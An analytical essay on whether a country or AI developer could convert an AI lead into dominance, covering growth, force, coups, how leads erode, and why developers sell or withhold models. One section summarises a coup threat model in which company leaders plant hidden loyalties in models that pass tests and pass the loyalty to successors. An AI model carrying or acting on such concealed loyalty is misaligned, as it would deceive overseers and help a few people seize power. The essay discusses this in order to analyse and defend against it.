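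Countries that trade with each other can grow like one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share that far. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they would not need such a rise.

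The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers. Making advanced chips, for example, takes machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of ASML's knowledge to replace them. If a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, as Forethought imagines it might, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

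A more serious objection is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. After AGI, the United States might have plenty of AI labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers would still be elsewhere. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and their systems would show German workers how to build advanced robots. Washington could forbid such sales, but that would cost American companies revenue and might hand the business to Chinese ones. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It is unsure whether any country would do that.

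A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks copying would become much harder if AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and a foreign government would have nobody to recruit as a spy. Even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. Leaving the research to AI systems might protect ideas inside a data centre, but it would do less to protect a robot, which any foreign buyer could take apart.

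Members of a dominant bloc might also hesitate to outgrow the rest of the world, because part of the bloc could later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together. A single country faces less of this risk, since its government can stop its regions from breaking away.

Economic growth driven by better technology would eventually slow as the leader approached physical limits, and the others could then catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output might capture 90% or more of the rest, and others could not overcome that disadvantage by copying its technology.

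A company would find all this much harder. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings). Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about 400 trillion dollars, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with one trillion dollars' worth and doubled it every month, it would have 512 trillion after nine months. Forethought expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would give it only 1.7 trillion dollars after nine months. According to a later note, much faster doubling is more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. Even then, the company would have to keep its monopoly the whole time and persuade its government not to intervene.

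### Using force

According to Amadori and colleagues, people who hold the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence to bring military superiority through missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that could leave an enemy unable to retaliate, and automated factories that could produce enormous numbers of weapons. A country with these advantages might be able to make its rivals shut down their AI programmes just by threatening them.

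Deterrence matters most here. A state that can still destroy its enemy's cities after losing every other contest has not been dominated. The actor in the lead would have to be confident, without a real test, that it could stop nearly all retaliation, because a single mistake could kill millions of people.

A company might use cyberattacks to damage its competitors' models or data centres. The competitors could restore their systems from copies, buy new hardware and call the police, so the attack would delay them rather than end the competition. To stop them from recovering, the company would have to keep attacking them and defy the government, and for that it would need much the same advantages as a state.

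Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that an advantage large enough for any of this will appear. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. Level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15, but it might not be against one at level 29. If AI improves gradually and rivals stay close, there may never be a moment when one of them can overpower the rest. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. Armies still need large numbers of weapons such as drones, which have to be built, and robotics has improved more slowly than software.

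The research feedback loop could widen the gap between two developers, perhaps by many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but reply that very fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no person or state would have the advantage.

Rivals could act before the leader's advantage was complete. A foreign intelligence agency could steal the weights of the best model. One widely used scale rates AI developers' security from 1 to 5, where a developer at 5 can withstand the most determined attacks by the best-equipped states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about 2 or 3 and think they cannot reach 4 or 5 within a few months. A state that could not steal the model could sabotage the leader's data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. However, a thief would still need enough chips and skilled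 staff to use the weights, and AI might eventually make computer systems much easier to defend.

Rivals can only respond in time to a lead they know about, and much of the evidence for it may be private. A government could miss a real breakthrough at a foreign company, or attack over one that never happened. So although the threat of attack makes dominance less likely, it also raises the risk of war.

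### Doing without other people's cooperation

A company that came close to dominance would first have to deal with its own government, which has strong reasons to stop a private firm from acquiring military power. Grogan argues that states have always taken control of technologies that change the balance of power, and that the United States has begun to do this with AI. His main example is the US decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and exclude it from government contracts. This shows that a government can punish an AI company, but not that it can contain one, since Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter.

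Forethought describes how a company might keep the government from intervening. It could lobby for favourable rules, fight antitrust cases in court for years and warn that any disruption would harm the economy. It could also make officials so dependent on its AI that they would not risk shutting it down. All this would be difficult if officials saw the company as a threat to national security. A government that seized the company would hold the monopoly instead.

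Government power also depends on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take over the state and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could remove this obstacle. Davidson, who works at Forethought, studies whether a few people could use superhuman AI to seize power over a country, or even the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even an established democracy could be vulnerable and describes three ways a coup might happen.

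A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him or her, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order. This would require AI and robots that could do those jobs, and the replacement would happen in public, so legislators and judges would have time to object. They could insist that military AI follow the law rather than any individual. The danger is that each step might look like an ordinary effort to save money or keep up with a foreign army.

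The leaders of an AI company could instead make their models secretly loyal to them. The models would behave normally in tests and everyday use, and would help the leaders only when it mattered. If armies and ministries used these models, the leaders would not need the consent of those institutions to take control. Models that did AI research could also pass the loyalty on to their successors, so the leaders might have to plant it only once. But it would take precise training to keep the loyalty hidden and still working years later, and any engineer who knew about it could report it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

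A small group could also keep the best models for itself. It could use them to plan strategy, develop weapons, persuade people and break into computers, while its potential opponents had only weaker AI. Unlike the other two plans, this one does not require AI to control any weapons at the start. The group could build up its power until it was ready to act. Its private models would have to be much better than everyone else's, so a comparable model at another company would spoil the plan. The models would also have to comply with the group's requests, so developers could make the plan harder by training them to refuse.

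Companies already give a few people a lot of formal power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A separate trust generally elects a majority of the board, which limits the founders' control. Such rules would matter much more if AI did the work of employees who can now threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

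The routes could also reinforce one another. According to Forethought, the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world is that too many people inside it would profit from trade. A group that seized the government could use obedient AI to run it and stop companies from selling technology abroad, which would remove that obstacle.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see sharing partly as a defence against such a group. They want developers to give several parties access to their most capable systems, so that those meant to check a leader's power have AI as good as the leader's. Selling a weaker version to the public would not achieve this. Merging the leading laboratories into one, as in the "Demis plan", could make matters worse, because no competitor would have a comparable model and everyone outside would depend on the merged laboratory for access.

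## What wears a lead away

Turning a lead into control takes time, and rivals keep working in the meantime. They may make the same discoveries independently, or get them from the leader through its publications, its former staff, its models' answers or a stolen copy of the weights. They also buy chips and raise money from many of the same companies as the leader. These channels can take anywhere from days to years to work. The leader can restrict nearly all of them, but doing so usually slows its own research or reduces its sales.

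### Independent discovery

Frontier developers train similar models on similar data, so they often reach the same results without copying each other. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used an unreleased model to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for 27 years.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of switches and a set of rules that each involve three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to work out whether the switches can be set so that every rule holds at once. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the work would grow exponentially with n whatever method was used. Both companies' models found a method that takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, where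 the O allows for a constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

The two models found their methods on the same day, 16 October, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that its model needed 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, and Anthropic followed within hours. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Impagliazzo said the timing was a complete shock to him.

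This is good evidence that the two companies had similar unreleased ability in mathematics. If one had been six months ahead, it could probably have solved the problem in the spring, provided it had tried. But a tie to the day is suspicious even for equally good models, and the two results may have had a common trigger. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had put more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers online. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of this autumn's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions). Anthropic's paper cites several earlier works on tensors. If both models built on the same recent ideas, the tie partly reflects how fast published work spreads.

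Scientific American describes a smaller coincidence of this kind, in which two teams submitted proofs of the same result on the same day. Both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Members of both teams had heard the same open question at a research institute in Berkeley earlier that month.

The companies could also have reached the same result with unequal models if the one with the weaker model searched harder. An internal OpenAI model disproved a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, and a mathematician soon got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could buy, to reproduce the result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that OpenAI therefore had not shown that its internal model was an advance. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Anthropic's Mythos could solve the problem too,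 often by a different route.

The tie also doesn't show how much harder a problem either model could solve. It covers only two companies and one field, mathematics, where AI is unusually strong because a computer can check the answers. It therefore doesn't show whether Google or Alibaba had a comparable model, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic are equally good at automating AI research. The two companies also published proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November, but this is weaker evidence because a company with a finished proof can choose when to publish it.

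Even a rumour can help a rival catch up. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), they then set their new internal model to work on the problems that were still open, using about 10,000 agents and a budget in the millions of dollars. A week later OpenAI announced that it had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI made the effort only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one prize problem. Knowing that AI could solve such problems was reason enough for OpenAI to spend the money, even without Anthropic's method.

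The leader cannot stop its rivals from working out ideas for themselves. It can forgo publicity and keep quiet about what its models have achieved, and it can try to deny rivals the chips they need to search for the same result.

### Published work and departing staff

A rival can read a published method the day it appears, but usually needs months to build it into a new model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published how it had trained its V3 model cheaply. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or learned numbers, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it with less precise arithmetic to save on hardware. The reported training cost was under six million dollars, excluding earlier experiments. Grogan notes that American developers already knew these techniques and had invented some of them. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 matched o1, a model OpenAI had first shown about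 four months before.

Leaders also read their followers' papers, so a leader that keeps its own methods secret can still use everything its rivals publish. Frontier developers have become more secretive. In 2023, for example, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method. A secretive leader loses outside criticism, and may find it harder to recruit researchers who want to publish.

A developer can also publish its models' results without giving away the ability to produce more. A rival can learn a great deal of mathematics from OpenAI's 700 papers without learning how to train the model that wrote them. Paturi, who is helping to review the refutations of his hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that a public proof does not give others equal access to the tools behind it (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). Impagliazzo added that a human mathematician can share the thinking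 that led to a proof, which is often more valuable than the proof, and that the nearest equivalent here would be access to the model.

Employees who leave an AI company take unpublished knowledge with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their company overtook OpenAI's revenue in about five years. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in early 2025. In July 2026 the company released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026).

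An established company can move faster by hiring researchers who already know what works. In mid-2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed, Meta recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a new laboratory. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scores 131 on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Muse Spark, which Meta released a year later, scores 155, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the new staff do not account for all of the improvement.

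Leading developers can discourage employees from leaving by giving them shares that they forfeit if they leave early. But California, where most of the American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A developer can also limit how much each employee knows, but researchers who cannot discuss their work tend to repeat each other's mistakes. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know secrets that they could take to a competitor.

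### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can begin the day the stronger model goes on sale, and it saves much of the expense of producing good training examples. The developer still needs chips and a capable model of its own to train. A company that only distilled would always be behind the models it was copying.

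The leader can limit how much each customer uses, watch for accounts that seem to be collecting training data, and hide the model's detailed reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and a persistent buyer may get around them. A developer that withholds its best model completely prevents customers from collecting training data from it, but gives up the revenue from selling access.

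On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended it as standard practice, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026).

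An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could widen their lead considerably by policing their customers. If distillation is only one factor among several, Chinese developers would stay fairly close even without access to American models.

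The public evidence does not settle this. Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, do worse on tests with secret questions than on public ones. Distillation could produce that pattern if the copying developers mostly collected answers to questions like those in public tests. But Epoch AI's simpler explanation is that developers of open models tune them harder for public tests. DeepSeek's engineering supports the view that distillation explains only part of these models' progress, since nobody can learn to train a model on fewer chips by reading another model's answers.

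A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind in fields where American developers withhold their strongest systems. Cybersecurity is one such field, and open models seem to be further behind there than in general. But the available figures come from different months and different tests, so this is only weak evidence.

### Stolen weights and shared suppliers

Theft is the fastest way to erode a lead. Someone who copies the weights and has enough chips to run them has the leader's model the same day. Unlike distillation, theft also works on withheld models. But the thief gets one model, not the ability to make the next one, so the leader could be ahead again within months if its research continues. The exception would be a model good enough to do AI research by itself, which the thief could use to start a research feedback loop.

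The leader can keep the weights on fewer machines, give fewer people access to them and limit how fast data can leave the building. Limiting the transfer speed helps because the files are large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. These precautions slow down the leader's own researchers, who need to work with the model every day.

Shared suppliers erode a lead more slowly, but they help nearly every developer. Nvidia sells each new generation of chips to several rivals, so a gain from better hardware rarely stays with one of them. Tunguz attributes part of a jump in capability in 2026 to the first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, citing examples from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But delivery and data-centre construction can take a year or more, and American export controls keep many of the best chips from Chinese buyers.

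Investors also have reasons to keep several developers going. According to Grogan, Microsoft has put about 13 billion dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon committed eight billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Google invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power while competing against it with Gemini. All three investors run large cloud businesses, so they earn money when the developers they fund buy computing power. A leader could demand exclusive contracts or design its own chips, but it would have to persuade suppliers to turn away some of their best customers.

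A supplier may also learn from a customer who is a rival. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working on Navier–Stokes with an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge. The project's drafts went into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. After OpenAI announced its solution, Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

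### How many months the followers are behind

Researchers usually measure how fast leads disappear by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The lag since that date averaged four months, a gap of eight points on Epoch's index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

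The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch repeatedly drew random samples of them and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best open model when it came out in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 had not yet caught up with it.

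Epoch AI earlier estimated that the lag averaged three months and seven points from January 2023 to October 2025. The gap may have grown a little since then, or not at all, since the 90% confidence interval for the newer figure runs from seven to eleven points.

Others have used different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each record-setting open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The lag was 3.4 months in June 2026 and has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more recent results for particular skills.

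| Test | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Assembling IKEA furniture from photos, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
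| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lags are probably more accurate for most practical purposes, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a four-month lead gives a 1.8-fold advantage and an eight-month lead a 3.3-fold one. Both are far smaller than the advantage a developer would need to dominate everyone else.

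Even when the lag is short, open models can also be considerably worse than the best closed ones. In June the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had caught up with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, and yaroslavvb notes that Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

The next big open release was Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 and by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On these tests, K3 was about level with one leading American model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and behind another, Fable 5.

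K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so nobody can run the full model on a home computer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open weights mainly move power to whoever owns the compute.

Closed models are also among the followers. Alibaba's newest flagship is closed, so a measure of open models can miss the best Chinese one. Meta sells closed models too, and its position shows that money does not guarantee a quick recovery. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 at 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*. OpenAI had the second-best model. Meta's score does not cover its stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and Arena's voters put Muse Wonder ahead of Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index before, so the November scores may not be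 comparable with those from June.

### What public comparisons leave out

Nearly all these figures compare models that people outside the company can use. The real lead also depends on what each developer has in-house:

real lead = public lead + leader's hidden progress − follower's hidden progress

Suppose the leader's best product is four months ahead of the follower's, and both have better models they haven't released. If the leader's private model is three months ahead of its own product and the follower's is one month ahead of its own, the real lead is six months. If those two figures are reversed, the real lead is two months.

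Developers withhold models for safety and commercial reasons, and sometimes say little about them. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, it described the model responsible as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its best product at the time. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, but no score for it on the general index. Epoch warns that such missing scores probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Between two closed developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, they could make the lead look either larger or smaller than it is.

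Mathematical proofs are one of the few ways outsiders can assess withheld models, because anyone can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Developers could also publish figures about their internal use of AI. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, up from zero in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Leading" meant that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Anthropic urged other developers to publish similar figures using a common method. A rival's figure would show whether Anthropic's research feedback loop was unusually far along, which product rankings cannot show.

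## Why a developer would sell its best model or keep it

A developer that has trained a better model can sell it to anyone, offer it to a few chosen partners or let only its own staff use it. Selling brings in money, but rivals can then use the model in their own work and learn from its answers. Keeping the model protects the lead, but the developer has to pay for its next model some other way.

### What selling brings in

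Money is the main reason to sell. Anthropic still spends more than it earns, so customers or investors have to cover the difference, and investors are more willing to fund it when customers are buying. Within two weeks this year, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

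Customers also find faults that a developer's staff might miss or tolerate. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in early September in response to complaints about their cost, how they shared data and how readily they refused requests. Staff who use a model for free would probably not have complained about the cost.

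Selling may also win political goodwill, though this is harder to measure. In August 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that ordinary people suspect AI companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought the most accurate criticism of the companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised (The Indian Express, 2026). A developer could still use a withheld model to discover a drug, but most people are more likely to notice a model they can use.

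### What keeping protects

A developer can use a new model in its own research whether or not it sells it, so withholding the model speeds up that research only by freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers. Withholding it does more to slow down competitors, who cannot use the model to write their code or run their experiments. That help is becoming more valuable. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers increasingly used coding agents at every stage of their work, although the agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

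Withholding a model also prevents distillation through customer accounts, which can take little data. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. A large business customer could generate that many transcripts in ordinary work, so volume alone would not expose an attacker.

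The developer can also use a withheld model to build products that its customers cannot match. If the model could help someone break into a bank or make a weapon, withholding it also keeps it from people who would try, unless they steal it.

### Why a narrow lead might favour hoarding

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, an essay published in July 2026, argues that whether a developer should sell access to its best model depends on how far ahead it is. If one or two developers have a long lead, they should sell access at a high markup, because buyers have no comparable alternative. If several developers are level, competition will push down the price of access, and the profits will go to whoever builds the best products or owns the compute. A developer with a narrow lead will soon have to compete on products anyway, so it may do best to withhold its model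 and use the remaining months of its lead to build products that others cannot yet make.

The newsletter put OpenAI and Anthropic in this last position, with perhaps five to seven developers near the top. Both already sell products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that compete with some of their customers' products.

Suppose a developer can make a profit of 2 billion dollars a month by selling access to its model, but only until rivals catch up. If it keeps the model to itself instead, it can build better products and win customers worth 12 billion dollars in total, however long its lead lasts.

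| Length of lead (invented figures) | Profit from selling | Profit from keeping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $8bn | $12bn | Keep |
| 6 months | $12bn | $12bn | Either |
| 12 months | $24bn | $12bn | Sell |

The table agrees with Big Technology because, in this example, a longer lead raises the profit from selling the model but not from products. If every extra month also let the developer build another $2 billion worth of products, keeping the model would be more profitable however long the lead. Big Technology does not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

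Distillation and investors' reactions could also change whether selling or keeping the model pays better. If selling lets rivals distil the model and shortens the lead by 25%, the break-even lead rises from six months to eight. If withholding the model alarms investors and raises the developer's funding costs by 5 billion dollars, the break-even lead falls to three and a half months. Open models trail closed ones by about four months. With a lead of that length and both effects, keeping the model is worth only a billion dollars more than selling it.

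The argument also treats the model mainly as a source of income. If the model could run a self-sustaining research feedback loop, a developer with a long lead might gain more by keeping it than by selling it, because each month of research would extend the lead. So a long lead favours selling only if the model is worth more to customers than it is to the developer for research.

So far, developers have kept selling access to their new models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced in November that its new flagship would be available through ChatGPT and to outside programmers, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the same month. That may be partly because a stock-market listing is a bad time to give up revenue. Big Technology itself expected hoarding to "demolish" the companies' revenue from selling access, and noted that Altman had just disavowed the idea. Anthropic has now completed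 its listing, although its shareholders will still watch its sales.

The case where one developer has a long lead matters most for the question of monopoly. A developer with no serious rivals might sell its model to the whole world simply because that was most profitable.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer withholding its strongest model. After early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, Anthropic held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving staff wide access on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in its *System Card* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available, largely because the skills that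 help defenders could also help attackers.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. The *Claude Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. The price was 25 dollars per million tokens sent to the model and 125 dollars per million tokens it produced, but Anthropic promised up to 100 million dollars in free credits. That would average about two million dollars for each of the first 50 or so organisations.

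These terms fit the safety explanation fairly well. Anthropic was giving away a lot of usage, and it included Google, a direct competitor. A developer that only wanted to deny its rivals the model would have left Google out. But the terms did not let Google use the model to build better AI, while Anthropic's own staff could use it for coding and research. A mixture of caution and self-interest would have produced the same terms. The high price also suggests the model was expensive to run, so Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve everyone.

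| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's strongest announced model |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations, for cybersecurity only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Anyone, as Fable 5, with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology; existing partners, as Mythos 5 |
| November | Anyone, as Fable 5.2; vetted security teams and life scientists, as Mythos 5.2 |

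By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had access or would soon get it. The rest had to wait for the partners' repairs to reach them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so any head start it gave defenders would be temporary.

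On 2 June Anthropic said that a general release would need strong safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. It released Fable 5 one week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting help with hacking or sensitive biology. Anthropic may have wanted safeguards precise enough to stop attackers while letting defenders work, then settled for blocking more requests from both. That would reconcile the two announcements, and it fits the later complaints about refusals. Even so, anyone who relied on the 2 June statement would have expected a much longer wait.

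Access has widened since, apart from an interruption in June, when the American government restricted exports of both models. Mythos 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million tokens in and 40 dollars per million out, 68% less than Mythos Preview. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic attributes the differences in scores between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. The public therefore gets nearly everything the model can do, except the uses that Anthropic considers dangerous. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic still restricts Mythos mainly to keep a general research advantage.

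Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5 does less good if attackers can get similar models elsewhere. In August, ai.rud.is argued that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was already as capable as Mythos 5. That may be an overstatement, since in October Epoch AI still put open models months behind in cybersecurity. But Anthropic's reason for the restriction will weaken as open models improve.

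### Anthropic's Model 2

Four months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and that staff used both models heavily for coding, generating data and work that the models carry out largely on their own. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and never intends to sell.

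Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so this test does not simply follow general ability.

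Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have kept Model 2 because it was too specialised to sell, because it was too dangerous, or because Anthropic worried that it would help others move faster. He adds that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which would make selling an even stronger model less attractive. A developer that wanted to speed up its feedback loop would keep a model that was only slightly better in general but much better at research. However, an experiment in automating research might produce the same model. Model 2 is therefore better evidence than Mythos that a developer can have a private research advantage, but it does not show that Anthropic withheld the model to gain one.

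### OpenAI's mathematics model

OpenAI has withheld its mathematics model but published much of its output. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 papers, which fall into 372 groups of related results. It also released computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

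OpenAI released 722 AI-written maths papers under an open licence, but it kept the model that wrote them and did not disclose the model's name. It also did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot easily test whether a model already on sale could produce the same results. OpenAI gets public credit for the discoveries without releasing the model.

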